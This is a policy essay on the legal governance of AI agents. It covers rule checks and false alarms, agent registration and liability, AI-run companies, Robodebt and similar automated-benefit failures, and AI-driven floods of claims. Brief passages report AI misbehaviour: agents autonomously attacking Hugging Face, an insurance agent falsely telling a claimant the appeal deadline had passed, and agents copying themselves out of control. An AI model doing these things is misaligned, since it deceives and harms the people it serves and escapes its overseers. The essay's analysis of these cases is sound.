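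Processing the documents cost about $20. The system found a rule in 55% to 76% of the passages that human annotators had selected. The details of its rules were much less accurate, scoring 0.24 to 0.30 out of 1 for similarity to the human versions. Datla and colleagues overstate this result when they describe the rules as closely matching the human ones. They also report that the system can confuse "may", "should" and "shall". In the housing scheme, this could make the hardship waiver mandatory.

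Datla and colleagues then used three of the HIPAA rules to filter an AI assistant's answers. Over 60 prompts, the share of answers that broke a rule fell from 34% to 5%, as judged by another language model. Nearly all the improvement came from 40 deliberately difficult prompts, because on ordinary ones the assistant broke a rule only 2% of the time even without the filter. The study does not report how often the filter blocked a proper answer, which matters most when violations are rare.

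### False alarms when violations are rare

Suppose agents propose 1,000,000 acts, of which 1,000 are unlawful. A check catches 99% of the unlawful acts and wrongly blocks 1% of the lawful ones:

| | Unlawful acts | Lawful acts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 990 | 9,990 | 10,980 |
| Allowed | 10 | 989,010 | 989,020 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 990 of the 10,980 blocks, about 9%, are correct. The check wrongly blocks just 1% of lawful acts, but there are 999 lawful acts for every unlawful one, so most of the blocks are wrong. If one act in ten were unlawful, about 92% of the same check's blocks would be correct.

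Catching more violations would hardly raise the share of correct blocks above 9%. Even if the check caught all 1,000 violations, about 91% of its blocks would still be wrong. Reducing false alarms would help far more. If the check wrongly blocked one lawful act in 1,000 instead of one in 100, half of its blocks would be correct.

The agency could send every blocked act to an official. At ten minutes each, reviewing 10,980 acts would take 1,830 hours, roughly a year's full-time work. The official would see about ten false alarms for every real violation and might start approving acts without reading them. If there are too many escalations, AULA narrows the agent's mandate or requires a second approver. These measures limit the damage but don't make either approver read more carefully.

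A second check on the blocked acts could reduce the workload. If it were as accurate as the first and made its mistakes independently, about 980 real violations and 100 false alarms would stay blocked, so about 91% of the blocks would be correct. It would also release about ten real violations. But if both checks used the same model or the same wrong income figure, the second would tend to repeat the first one's mistakes. For this reason, Blycha and colleagues recommend spreading safeguards across different mechanisms, models and organisations.

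How a check should respond also depends on the rule. A check for "Never pay more than 300 a month" produces almost no false alarms if the records are right, so it can block a larger payment. A language model's judgment that a tenant lacked a good reason is much less reliable, so a check based on it should only refer the claim to an official. Wrongly blocking an act can do harm, since a tenant who does not receive a grant may be unable to pay the rent.

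### What perfect prevention would remove

People sometimes have good reason to break a rule, as when a driver speeds in an emergency. *Governing Governance* (2017) considers it a drawback that regimentation does not allow such exceptions. The driver of an ordinary car can speed and explain afterwards to a police officer or a court.

Designers can build exceptions into a check for emergencies they foresee. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes a bronze tiger tally from the ancient Chinese state of Qin. A commander could mobilise fifty or more armoured troops only if his half of the tally matched the ruler's, except when beacon fires signalled an emergency. For unforeseen emergencies, a check needs an override that a named person can use and must later justify using.

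Perfect prevention would also end official leniency. A housing officer might accept a payslip a day late from a tenant who was in hospital, but an online form that closes at midnight gives the officer no such chance. Leniency can be unfair, because officials may show it only to some people. Still, the legislature should decide whether to abolish it, rather than a form's designer doing so by accident. Blycha and colleagues plan procedures for "grace" and "reinstatement" in AULA but have not yet specified them.

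Courts strike down some bad laws only after people break them. In 1955 police in Montgomery, Alabama, arrested Claudette Colvin for refusing to give up her bus seat to a white passenger. She became a plaintiff in *Browder v. Gayle*, the case that ended segregation on the city's buses. Courts can sometimes review a rule before anyone breaks it, but a breach lets them see how the rule affects people. In the housing case, a tenant's agent might check the published threshold and decline to file a claim at 2,100. The agency would never issue a refusal, so the tenant would have nothing to challenge.

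Violations can also show which rules need changing. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) describes a system that records when agents obey or break norms, and in what circumstances, so that it can revise the norms. A check that blocks violations can still collect some of this information by recording the attempts. If officials overturn most blocks under one rule, the agency should review that rule.

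If an act is easy to undo, the agency could check it afterwards instead of blocking it. For example, if the only problem is a late payslip, it could pay the grant first and check the claim later. However, a tenant who turns out not to qualify may already have spent the money.

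## Tracing an agent's acts to someone who must answer for them

Runtime checks will miss some unlawful acts, and many agents will operate without any check. When an agent causes harm, the victim needs somebody to pay, and the people who could have prevented it need a reason to be more careful. A court can only give orders to an identified defendant. Hadfield explains that a claimant must deliver legal papers to a particular person or company, usually at a registered address, and that the court must have power over that defendant. Punishing the software is no substitute, since *Law at the Speed of AI* finds no demonstrated effect of a later penalty on what an agent does next.

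Agents also make it harder to find a defendant. A human employee who commits fraud is still the same person a month later, but an agent that commits fraud may by then have split into fifty copies, merged with another company's agent or ceased to exist. A fraudster can run an agent on rented servers under a false name. Agents can also create other agents. A company has to register a new subsidiary, as Blycha and colleagues point out, but an agent can copy itself without registration, and the person responsible for the original may not know about the copy.

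In July 2026, OpenAI's agents autonomously attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the attack was eventually traced to OpenAI. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that it had endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards. But OpenAI is a large company with a known address, and Hadfield and colleagues warn that future attacks could be harder to trace.

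### The legal attribution gap

Blycha and colleagues use the term "legal attribution gap" for the lack of any system that can answer six questions about every act, as fast as the agent acts and with evidence a court can rely on. Suppose the tenant's agent brings in another company's agent to negotiate, and that second agent signs the lease. The questions are then:

1. Did the second agent act for the tenant or for the company that supplied it?
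2. Did the tenant's authority pass validly from one agent to the next?
3. Did the tenant have the legal capacity to sign? A child usually doesn't.
4. What rights and obligations does the lease create?
5. Can the landlord or the tenant enforce them, and how?
6. If somebody loses money, who is liable and for how much?

*Law at the Speed of AI* argues that neither technical protocols nor courts can currently answer any of these questions fast enough. That standard is demanding, because people make deals every day without knowing how a court would answer the last two. The first question is the most urgent, because a court with good records can work out liability two years later but can do very little if nobody knows whom the agent was acting for.

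### Registration proposals

Agent registration is an official or private record of who is responsible for an agent and what authority the agent has. Hadfield compares it to the ways states made their populations identifiable. The Qin state in China imposed surnames from the fourth century BCE, partly to tax people. Company registers later gave courts a name and address for businesses with many owners. The United States has no equivalent for agents, though China already registers algorithms and chatbots.

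Hadfield would have the state enforce registration through an agent's customers and trading partners. Employers face penalties if they don't check that a new worker may legally work, and banks must check that a business is registered before opening its account. Anyone dealing with an agent could have a similar duty to verify its registration. If the agent broke the law, the authorities could cancel its registration. Nobody could then lawfully deal with it, so it would quickly lose its economic value. This would work only if other parties checked regularly, since an agent could lose its registration after the first check.

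Hadfield and colleagues describe a more private system designed at an August 2026 workshop. It relies on existing and proposed technical standards, so companies could adopt it without new legislation. But while joining is voluntary, fraudsters have no reason to do so unless their victims begin refusing unregistered agents.

The legal scholar Kevin Werbach proposes three tiers of registration, the highest of which requires a bond. A bond is money, or a guarantee of money, that victims can claim if the registered party does not pay. It addresses the problem that the person behind the agent, even once identified, may have no money or property to take.

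### A deposit for a flat that someone else had rented

Suppose a letting firm's AI agent takes a deposit of 1,000 from the tenant for a flat that it has already let to someone else. Under the workshop design, the tenant could find the firm like this:

1. Registration. Before its agent starts work, the firm registers it with a registry, which issues a pseudonymous identifier. Like a car's licence plate, the identifier reveals little by itself, but the registry can link it to the firm. The registry also stores an "agent profile", which lists the underlying model, its test results, the firm's name and what the agent may do.
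2. Check. The tenant's agent decides how much to ask before it pays. It could skip the check, confirm only that the identifier exists, or query parts of the profile. With 1,000 at stake, it asks whether the other agent may take deposits. The registry confirms this without naming the firm.
3. Harm. The tenant arrives to find another family in the flat, and the letting agent stops replying.
4. Request. The tenant sends the registry the identifier and the payment record. A neutral third party holds the firm's name in a "data escrow" and will release it only through a legal process, so the tenant applies to a court.
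5. Disclosure. The court accepts that the deposit went to the agent with that identifier, and orders the third party to name the firm.
6. Claim. The tenant serves papers on the firm and sues for the deposit.

The profile helps determine who is liable, which the firm's name alone does not settle. It records that the firm authorised the agent to take deposits, so the firm would struggle to argue that the agent exceeded its authority. It also identifies the model, whose developer might be a second defendant.

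The weakest point is the court application, which could easily cost more than 1,000. The registry could accept simpler proof for small claims, but that would also make it easier for a stalker or a competitor to unmask somebody. The identifiers are also "pairwise", which in identity systems normally means that each party an agent deals with sees a different one. Ten cheated tenants might not realise that they all dealt with the same firm. Only the registry could notice the pattern, so it should compare complaints.

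Hadfield and colleagues also want identifiers to track an agent through copying and merging, whether it exists for 20 milliseconds or 20 years. Copies are manageable if each one inherits the original's principal. A merger of two firms' agents is harder, because each firm can blame the part that came from the other's agent. The workshop's outline has no procedure for that case.

### Surveillance, evasion and cost

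A central registry could reveal which agents a person uses and whom those agents deal with. For example, it might show that a tenant's agent contacted a debt adviser, a clinic and a divorce lawyer in one week. Hadfield and colleagues would limit what registries collect and who may use it, and the escrow keeps names hidden until a court orders their release. However, the queries can be revealing even without names. Registries should therefore delete routine queries quickly, and agents should rely on signed credentials that others can check without contacting the registry each time.

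Criminals could choose not to register, but they would lose access to banks, landlords and anyone else with a duty to check. This is a good deterrent for agents that trade, but an agent that breaks into a computer doesn't need its victim's agreement. Agents shut out of ordinary payments might also turn to cryptocurrencies, which have no built-in identity checks. Hadfield and colleagues suggest training agents to refuse cryptocurrency unless a person explicitly tells them to use it, but anyone running a model on their own computer could remove that training. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites research published by Anthropic in October 2026 on whether models could copy themselves without access to a data centre. An agent that escaped this way might have no principal to register.

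Registration could also burden people who use an agent once or twice a year. A tenant should not have to post a bond to claim a grant of 300. The workshop participants would base the requirements on the risk, much as people show identification to open a bank account but not to buy something with cash. The company supplying the tenant's agent could register it and keep the records linking it to each user, which would spare tenants the paperwork but leave that company holding a lot of private information.

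Another choice is how long an agent's bad record should last. Hadfield and Koh ask whether an agent that once broke a contract by accident should stay on a blacklist for ever. Old records warn future trading partners, but they can push business towards a few agents with long, good histories. It would make more sense to record serious violations against the principal, who could otherwise discard the agent and register a new one with a clean history.

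### Making the responsible person pay

Under negligence law, the tenant would have to show that the letting firm failed to take reasonable care, for example by not connecting its agent to an up-to-date list of vacant flats, and the firm would hold most of the evidence. Under strict liability, the firm would have to pay even if it had been careful, so the tenant would have to prove only the harm and its cause. Hadfield and Koh point out that few legal systems hold people liable for acts they could neither foresee nor avoid, and that even strict product liability now has exceptions for unforeseeable behaviour. A legislature that wanted strict liability for agents would have to decide whether to keep such exceptions.

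Blycha and colleagues worry that strict liability would deter people from using agents if they had no way to manage or insure the risk. Some deterrence is desirable, since a person who cannot pay for the harm an agent may cause probably shouldn't be running it. But neither form of liability has much effect on a defendant with no money.

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance each year of causing harm of 1,000,000. A better check would cost 2,000 a year and reduce the chance to 0.1%. The average harm would fall from 10,000 to 1,000 a year, so the check is clearly worth buying. Under strict liability, this is what three companies could expect to pay in damages each year:

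| Company | Without the check | With the check | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets over 1,000,000, victims always trace it | 10,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Assets over 1,000,000, victims trace it one time in ten | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |
| Assets of 10,000, victims always trace it | 100 | 10 | 90 |

The check costs 2,000, and only the company in the top row saves more than that by running it. The company with 10,000 cannot lose more than that, so harm of 1,000,000 costs it no more than harm of 10,000 would. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. Increasing the damages would not change its decision. The middle row shows why tracing matters even when the defendant is rich.

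A minimum capital requirement forces the company to have more to lose. In this example, the company would buy the check if it had about 222,000 at stake, because 0.9% of that is about 2,000. A requirement far below the full harm can therefore make a company careful, but a victim who lost 1,000,000 would still recover less than a quarter of it. A bond of the same size has a similar effect and is harder for the owners to withdraw before anyone sues.

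Insurance can cover the full harm without requiring a small company to own 1,000,000. A fair premium would be 10,000 without the check and 1,000 with it, so the discount would more than pay for the check. But if the insurer can't tell whether a company uses the check, companies with and without it pay the same premium, and neither has a reason to buy it. Insurers also prefer independent risks, but thousands of agents built on one model may all fail in the same week. An agent profile that names the model would at least show an insurer how many of its customers depend on the same model.

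### Companies run by agents

The law could let an agent operate through an entity that victims can sue directly, instead of tracing every act to a person. The entity would have legal personhood, meaning that it could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Companies have this status, and it does not imply consciousness or human rights. Hadfield thinks the law may move in this direction because tracing every deal to the individuals behind it is expensive, which is also why the law recognised companies. Such an agent would need assets or insurance to pay claims against it.

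In *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog), Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib propose the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI agents run. Its owners would be on public record. The government would give each A-corp a secret digital key to identify its agents and control its assets.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib expect this to influence the agents as well as compensate victims. An agent needs money and computing power to pursue any goal, and a court could seize both. The agent holding the key would therefore have reason to obey the law and to be careful about which other agents it trusted. Badly managed A-corps would run out of resources and dissolve. The argument is theoretical and assumes that agents plan around the threat of losing assets. The same pressure could favour A-corps that are good at hiding violations.

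In Delaware, the legal home of more than two million companies, the House of Representatives' draft *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) would create the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC) within a 30-month trial programme. Each AIC would have one owner, called its member, and an AI agent as its manager. The draft, dated 2 June 2026, had no bill number. A state representative told Spotlight Delaware, a local news outlet, that legislators would not consider it until 2027, so AICs do not yet exist.

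An AIC would have to identify itself much more openly than an agent in the workshop design. Before dealing with anyone, it would have to give its member's name and contact details, its registration number and a warning about the limits on liability. It could do business only with organisations, so it could not rent a flat to the tenant. However, the member could be a Delaware company, and Delaware does not generally require companies to publish who owns them.

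The draft also sets a rule for what an agent "knows", a question the court found difficult in *Quoine*. It presumes that the agent and the AIC know any fact the agent holds or can derive from its training, and that the agent intended the reasonably foreseeable consequences of its acts. This prevents an AIC from claiming ignorance of a message its agent received. But a language model can derive a huge number of facts from its training, so courts would have to decide what would rebut the presumption.

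On 29 May 2026, Argentina's government sent Congress a bill that would replace the 1972 company law and permit "automated companies" run by AI agents. According to Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, article 14 would require such a company to declare its automation in its charter and put "Automatizada" in its name. The company would also be liable, with its assets, for harm its agents cause. The three object that the bill has no system of keys or disclosure of owners, so a victim may be unable to tell which company's agent did the harm.

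The historian Yuval Noah Harari opposes corporate personhood for AI altogether, warning that it would give AI a master key to financial, economic and political systems. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib reply that agents are entering those systems anyway, and that it is better if they have registered names and assets a court can reach. That argument supports the A-corp more than it supports Argentina's bill.

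Senators heard objections about liability, state control, money laundering and jobs when the deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger, defended the bill in June (Muñoz, 2026, *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*). According to Diario Judicial's *Noticias del día* (2026), the most delicate legal problem is how to attribute intention, liability and proof when a company has no human operators. The bill then stalled until August, when committee debate resumed (Ybarra, 2026, *Senado*). Experts who addressed the committee that month disagreed about the bill (La Prensa, 2026, *El Senado retomó el debate sobre reforma de la Ley de Sociedades*), and no later stage is recorded. An apparently separate bill, Cámara de Diputados' *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*, combines automated companies with identification of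 their real owners.

### Entities as liability shields

A firm could put its riskiest agents into a company with almost no money and avoid paying for the harm they cause. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the main drafter of Delaware's proposal, told Spotlight Delaware that the liability shield is the incentive to join the trial. He argued that ordinary limited liability companies already protect their owners this way. But when a delivery company's driver injures someone, the victim can usually sue the driver too, whereas a company run by an agent may have no human employee to sue.

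Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), writing in Fortune, reply that an AIC must have enough capital, that officials can shut it down, and that consumer-protection and criminal law still apply. They add that banning such companies would push them offshore. Both have an interest in the proposal. Nay runs Norm Ai, which leads Delaware's partnership with industry, and Patibanda-Sanchez is secretary of state of Delaware, which gets about a third of its revenue from company taxes and fees.

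The Delaware House of Representatives draft has safeguards against abuse. The member loses protection if they use the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of law, or if they let it act outside its stated purpose when they knew, or should have known, that it was doing so. The member also remains liable for their own conduct.

How much the shield protects the member is less clear than its supporters suggest. The draft requires the member to top up the AIC's assets whenever they no longer exceed its liabilities by a minimum amount, and it lets creditors enforce that duty. Suppose an AIC with assets of 50,000 loses a lawsuit for 1,000,000. Read literally, the draft would let the victim demand the shortfall from the member, who would then have almost no protection. A court might instead limit the duty to losses from before the harm, and then the victim would get about 50,000. Legislators should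 settle which reading applies before anyone forms an AIC.

They should also decide how the minimum will vary with risk, because the draft leaves the amount to the secretary of state. When Spotlight Delaware asked whether an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant, Zeberkiewicz said "fair enough", then added that he did not believe a company would do that. An amount that suits an AIC selling computer code would be far too small for a power plant. The draft separately requires "sufficient capital" for the AIC's business, and officials could use that wording to demand more from AICs doing dangerous work.

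## Appealing and correcting automated decisions

If a housing agency's AI agent wrongly refuses a tenant's claim for a grant, a lawsuit can get the tenant compensation. But the tenant mostly wants the grant, and for that the agency has to change its decision.

The tenant first needs to receive notice of the refusal and the deadline for contesting it. They also need reasons specific enough to answer. If the notice says "income of 2,100 in May, according to your employer" rather than just "income too high", the tenant can reply that 300 of it was back pay from last year. An official with the power to change the decision should then look at the claim again, using the tenant's evidence. If the official also refuses, the tenant can go to a tribunal, an independent body that in Britain and Australia can usually replace the agency's decision with its own.

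An appeal corrects only one claim. If the agent misread a rule, the agency also has to correct the agent, search its records for everyone else the mistake affected, and pay them without waiting for complaints, because most of the other tenants refused for the same reason will never appeal.

An AI agent that talks to claimants could block an appeal at the start. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) includes a test in which a customer asked an insurance agent, built on Claude Sonnet 5, whether they could appeal against the refusal of an MRI scan. The agent falsely replied that the time limit had passed. One transcript doesn't show how often this happens, but an agency can avoid the risk by putting appeal rights in text that the model cannot rewrite. The best-documented failures involved much simpler software.

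### Robodebt's averaging formula

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019, used ordinary data-matching programs. A royal commission led by former judge Catherine Holmes reported on it in July 2023. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces the commission's overview.

Under the Social Security Act 1991, a person's benefit depended on what they actually earned in each fortnight, so that people got help when they had little or no work. The Department of Human Services in effect replaced this rule with a formula. Its software took the pay an employer had reported to the tax office and divided it evenly among the fortnights of the period the employer had given, often the whole year. If the averaged income would have entitled someone to less benefit than they had received in a fortnight, the software treated the difference as a debt.

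Suppose a benefit pays 600 a fortnight, minus half of any income above 200. Helen earns 2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and earns nothing for the other half. She claims the benefit only while she is out of work. Her average over the year is 1,000 a fortnight, which gives these results for each fortnight without work:

| | Using actual income | Using averaged income |
|---|---|---|
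| Income | 0 | 1,000 |
| Benefit due | 600 | 200 |
| Benefit received | 600 | 600 |
| Overpayment | 0 | 400 |

Over 13 fortnights, the false debt comes to 5,200. Robodebt also added a 10% penalty, which would bring it to 5,720. Helen reported her income correctly and owes nothing. The employer's yearly total of 26,000 is also correct, but the formula assigns half of it to the months when she had no job.

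The formula gives the right answer for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, but many benefit recipients don't. Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report on averaging for the royal commission, explained in The Conversation that averaging was especially unsuitable for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. Deanna Amato, whose court case later helped end the scheme, had worked full-time for about six months, but the department spread her pay over the whole year.

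### Making people disprove their debts

Before Robodebt, a mismatch between tax and benefit records only started an investigation. Officials reviewed about 20,000 files a year, contacted the people concerned and, if necessary, required employers to supply exact pay details. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 letters a week, and anyone who could not explain the mismatch got a debt.

The letters asked about income from as long as five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some letters went to old addresses. Officials left out the compliance team's phone number so that people would have to respond online. Other recipients logged on and confirmed their employer's yearly figure, as the letter instructed, without knowing that the software would then average it. By late January 2017, 76% of the people who had gone through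 the online system had debts that relied on averaging. The debt notices did not explain how the debt was calculated.

Staff could have caught many of these mistakes. In Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, a whistleblower warned that officers "are not allowed to check the results" against evidence people had already provided. The department also had a warning from its own 2015 pilots, in which only about 40% of people made contact. The commission concluded that about 60% of the planned reviews could therefore be expected to produce debts that were probably inaccurate.

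### Tribunal rulings that changed nothing

People could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and many who did won. According to *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024), the tribunal's first tier made 431 decisions that questioned averaging and about 114 that accepted it between 2016 and 2022. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. Carney had invited the department to the hearing and asked it to answer specific legal questions, but it did not attend and left two of the questions unanswered.

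The department corrected the debts of people who won at the tribunal but continued to average everyone else's income. It could do this because the tribunal did not publish first-tier decisions, so each loss affected only one debt. The department never appealed, because an appeal would have gone to the second tier, which usually did publish. A public loss could have ended the scheme. In May 2018 an official advised against one challenge because it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena".

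Officials also misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. In 2014, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, the department responsible for benefits policy, had advised that averaging might be inconsistent with the law. When officials gave the Ombudsman this advice, they falsely said that they had since changed the scheme to address the problem. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Serena Wilson, a senior official, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, and that another, Mark Withnell, had misled colleagues preparing the proposal for Cabinet. It cleared four other people. It referred nobody for prosecution because there was not enough admissible evidence.

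Two Federal Court cases in 2019 forced a change. In the first, the department recalculated Madeleine Masterton's debt as zero in the hope of ending the case. It also asked for advice from the Solicitor-General, who said in September that averaging alone could not establish a debt. The second case, Amato's, then ended with a court declaration to the same effect, more than two and a half years after Carney's ruling.

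### Refunds and two settlements

The government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). In 2020 the government promised to refund the money and cancel the unpaid debts. A class action settlement in 2021 added A$112 million, mostly in place of interest. At the time, the court saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful.

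The royal commission found such evidence, and the claimants used it to reopen the case. In June 2026 the court approved a second settlement, with A$475 million in compensation and up to A$73.5 million for legal and administrative costs. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Beach (2026) noted many documented deaths connected to the debts. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness because of such a death.

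The New Daily (2026) reports that about 125,000 people have registered for a share, so the average payment is roughly A$3,500 after the litigation funder's commission. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, fixed payments are expected between October 2026 and March 2027, and payments to people who choose an individual assessment are expected to start in mid-2028. Some of them will have waited more than ten years since their debt notice.

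The scheme cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to The New Daily. That almost exactly equals the cancelled debts plus the two settlements, so most of it is money the government was never owed.

### The Netherlands and Michigan

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the appeal system failed because the courts agreed with the tax authority, which demanded a whole year's childcare benefit back from parents who had made small mistakes. A parent who had received €10,000 and could not prove they had paid the last few hundred euros of their own share might have to repay all of it. The country's highest administrative court upheld this all-or-nothing approach until October 2019. The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims and promised each at least €30,000. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

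Software played a smaller part than in Australia. A self-learning risk model, whose indicators included whether a person had Dutch nationality, helped to select claims for checking, and officials then applied a harsh reading of the law. Correcting the model alone would not have saved the parents it had already selected. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) lists the dispute as lasting eight years.

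From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to detect fraud. Like Robodebt, MiDAS spread reported earnings evenly over a period, in this case a quarter. It sent questionnaires, often to online accounts that people no longer used, and treated a failure to reply as grounds for finding fraud. The penalty was up to four times the disputed benefit. When the state reviewed 40,195 findings that MiDAS had made alone, it found 85% were wrong. Michigan agreed in 2022 to pay US$20 million to settle a class action.

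### Whether human reviewers catch mistakes

Michigan also reviewed 22,589 fraud findings in which staff had played some part, and 44% were wrong. The lower error rate suggests that staff helped, although they may have handled different kinds of cases. Still, human review is not effective if 44% of the fraud findings are wrong.

Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to rely too much on a computer's output. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that occasionally missed events. Students without the aid responded correctly to 97% of the events that the aid missed, compared with 59% for students who had it.

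Experienced officials can be better at spotting an algorithm's errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child-protection hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had produced some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones. They also had the caller's account and other records, which could help them notice an odd score. In experiments in the Netherlands, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) found no sign that people deferred more to an algorithm than to the same advice from a human expert.

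The evidence therefore supports human review under certain conditions, chiefly that reviewers have information the machine didn't produce and are allowed to act on it. Robodebt's officers had such information but could not use it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly cannot perform the oversight required of them. He argues that agencies should have to show that their oversight works before they rely on it. The housing agency could do this by putting known errors in its reviewers' files and counting how many they catch.

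A human reviewer can even make a system harder to correct. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) describes how the insurer State Farm, which used almost two dozen automated tools, argued that employees ultimately handled each claim individually. If a court accepts this, customers may have to sue one by one, because they can no longer point to a single shared cause. But a similar argument by UnitedHealth, that its model only guided the people making decisions about patients' care, helped patients pursue a claim for breach of contract.

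### Citron's proposals and later reforms

The legal scholar Danielle Citron anticipated many of these problems in *Technological Due Process* (2008). In one of Citron's examples, programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's benefits system. Citron proposed that every system keep an audit trail of the rules it applied in each case, so that an agency could give real reasons for its decisions. Hearing officers would learn about automation bias and explain in writing any reliance on a computer's output. Agencies would publish and test their code, and would not automate decisions that need discretion.

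Citron also wanted courts to weigh the cost of a fair hearing against the losses of everyone affected by the same error. Paying an expert 20,000 to examine the housing agency's software is not worthwhile for one monthly grant of 300. But if the same bug has cost 5,000 tenants a month's grant each, the total loss is 1.5 million, far more than the expert's fee.

Governments have adopted requirements for notice and explanation more readily than requirements for audit trails and published code. European and British law gives people rights to contest automated decisions. Since 2019, Canada has required federal agencies to give notice, explain automated decisions and offer a way to challenge them. France goes further on openness by letting people ask for the main rules an algorithm applied to them. The EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to remain aware of automation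 bias, but awareness alone does not give them the time or evidence to resist it.

Australia has focused on its tribunals. The law that created a new Administrative Review Tribunal in 2024 requires it to publish decisions with significant legal conclusions or policy implications. The tribunal can compel an agency to attend, and its president must report systemic problems to ministers. A senior panel can also issue guidance decisions that other members must consider in similar cases. Kyrou, a judge who then led the old tribunal, would like to think that these powers would have brought action on Robodebt by March 2017. They would at least have made it much harder to hide the rulings. An agency can still avoid a guidance decision by settling the case first, as the department tried to do with Masterton.

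Reform of the automated systems has been slower. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a consistent legal framework with a clear path to review, plain-language explanations and business rules open to independent experts. It also proposed a body to audit automated decisions. The Australian Government accepted all the recommendations, at least in principle, but according to BTW Media, an official update in March 2026 still listed the framework and the audit work as unfinished.

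### When agents multiply claims and appeals

The tribunal made 545 first-tier decisions on averaging, about one for every 800 people with a Robodebt. Few people understood the calculation or had the confidence to challenge it. An AI agent could now read a debt notice, find the fortnightly rule and draft an appeal in minutes. If one person in ten had appealed, the tribunal would have faced about 43,000 cases. It could not have heard them all promptly, but the department would have been unable to keep that many appeals quiet.

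This pressure has already begun. *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Boughey, 2026) reports that language models have drastically increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies. For *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) used language models to search 12 countries for services under strain because AI had made requests easier to submit, then checked the results by hand. Of 2,288 candidate services, 84 in 11 jurisdictions met their criteria, which included a statement by an official or another reputable source that AI was partly responsible for the strain.

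Some German social courts, for example, largely blamed AI-generated claims for a 55% rise in cases in 2025, and some submissions ran to more than 4,000 pages. Requests were longer or more complex in 90% of the cases, and more numerous in 60%. The label "agentic" overstates the AI's role, because in nearly all of the cases people used a chatbot to write the text and did the rest themselves.

The 84 cases show that officials in many places believe AI is adding to their work, but they don't show how much work it adds. Schmitz and colleagues had figures over time for only 25 cases, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT existed. Their method also misses any increase that nobody has publicly linked to AI. Agents that complete short online forms are especially easy to miss, since their forms look the same as those people fill in.

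Fees are among the quickest responses, and Australia has considered reintroducing them for freedom-of-information requests. Suppose a tribunal charges 100 per appeal. A tenant with an even chance of winning back one month's grant of 300 can expect to recover 150 on average, so appealing is still worthwhile. A tenant with a one-in-four chance can expect only 75 and will probably give up. The fee won't deter a company with the same one-in-four chance of overturning a tax bill of 10,000. A tenant who can't afford the fee can't appeal at all, however strong their case. Exempting people on low incomes would solve that problem, but it would also exempt nearly everyone who applies for a housing grant.

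Other barriers have similar drawbacks. Japanese authorities used internet addresses to block some submissions to a public consultation, which is quick but can shut out genuine users. Compulsory in-person appointments are hard for people who are ill or live far away. Schmitz and colleagues expect such measures to contain most surges, but warn that they deter poorer and more vulnerable people most. They recommend that governments identify exposed services early, clarify which responses are legal, and add digital identity checks where a surge is likely. An identity check could enforce a limit of one open appeal per decision without charging a fee, but it would not prevent someone from filing a 4,000-page appeal.

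Grouping appeals by the rule in dispute would also help. If 5,000 tenants' agents all argue that the housing agency has misread "good reason", a tribunal could decide one representative case and the agency could apply the ruling to the rest. A sudden rise in one group of appeals would help the agency find its mistake. Hardship claims are harder to group because each depends on a family's circumstances. A structured form with a page limit would speed them up, but it would need to leave room for tenants to explain things the form's designer did not foresee.

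## Who owns the registries, protocols and rules that agents depend on

An AI agent that finds a tenant a flat, claims the housing grant and appeals a refusal must use systems that others own. The listings site can block it, a payment company can decline its card, and the grant agency may accept claims only from agents it recognises. These owners set conditions that agents have to meet, whether or not any legislature has approved those conditions.

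### Who controls each layer

| Layer | Who mostly controls it now | What they can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Model behaviour | Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Which requests an agent refuses |
| Communication protocols | Foundations backed by technology companies | What agents can tell each other, and how |
| Identity | Microsoft, Cloudflare and other suppliers | Which agents count as known |
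| Payments | Banks, card networks and payment companies | Spending limits, fees and who bears a loss |
| Access to websites | Site owners and their security suppliers | Which agents may enter and what they may do |
| Software that applies public law | Agencies and their contractors | How a rule works in practice |

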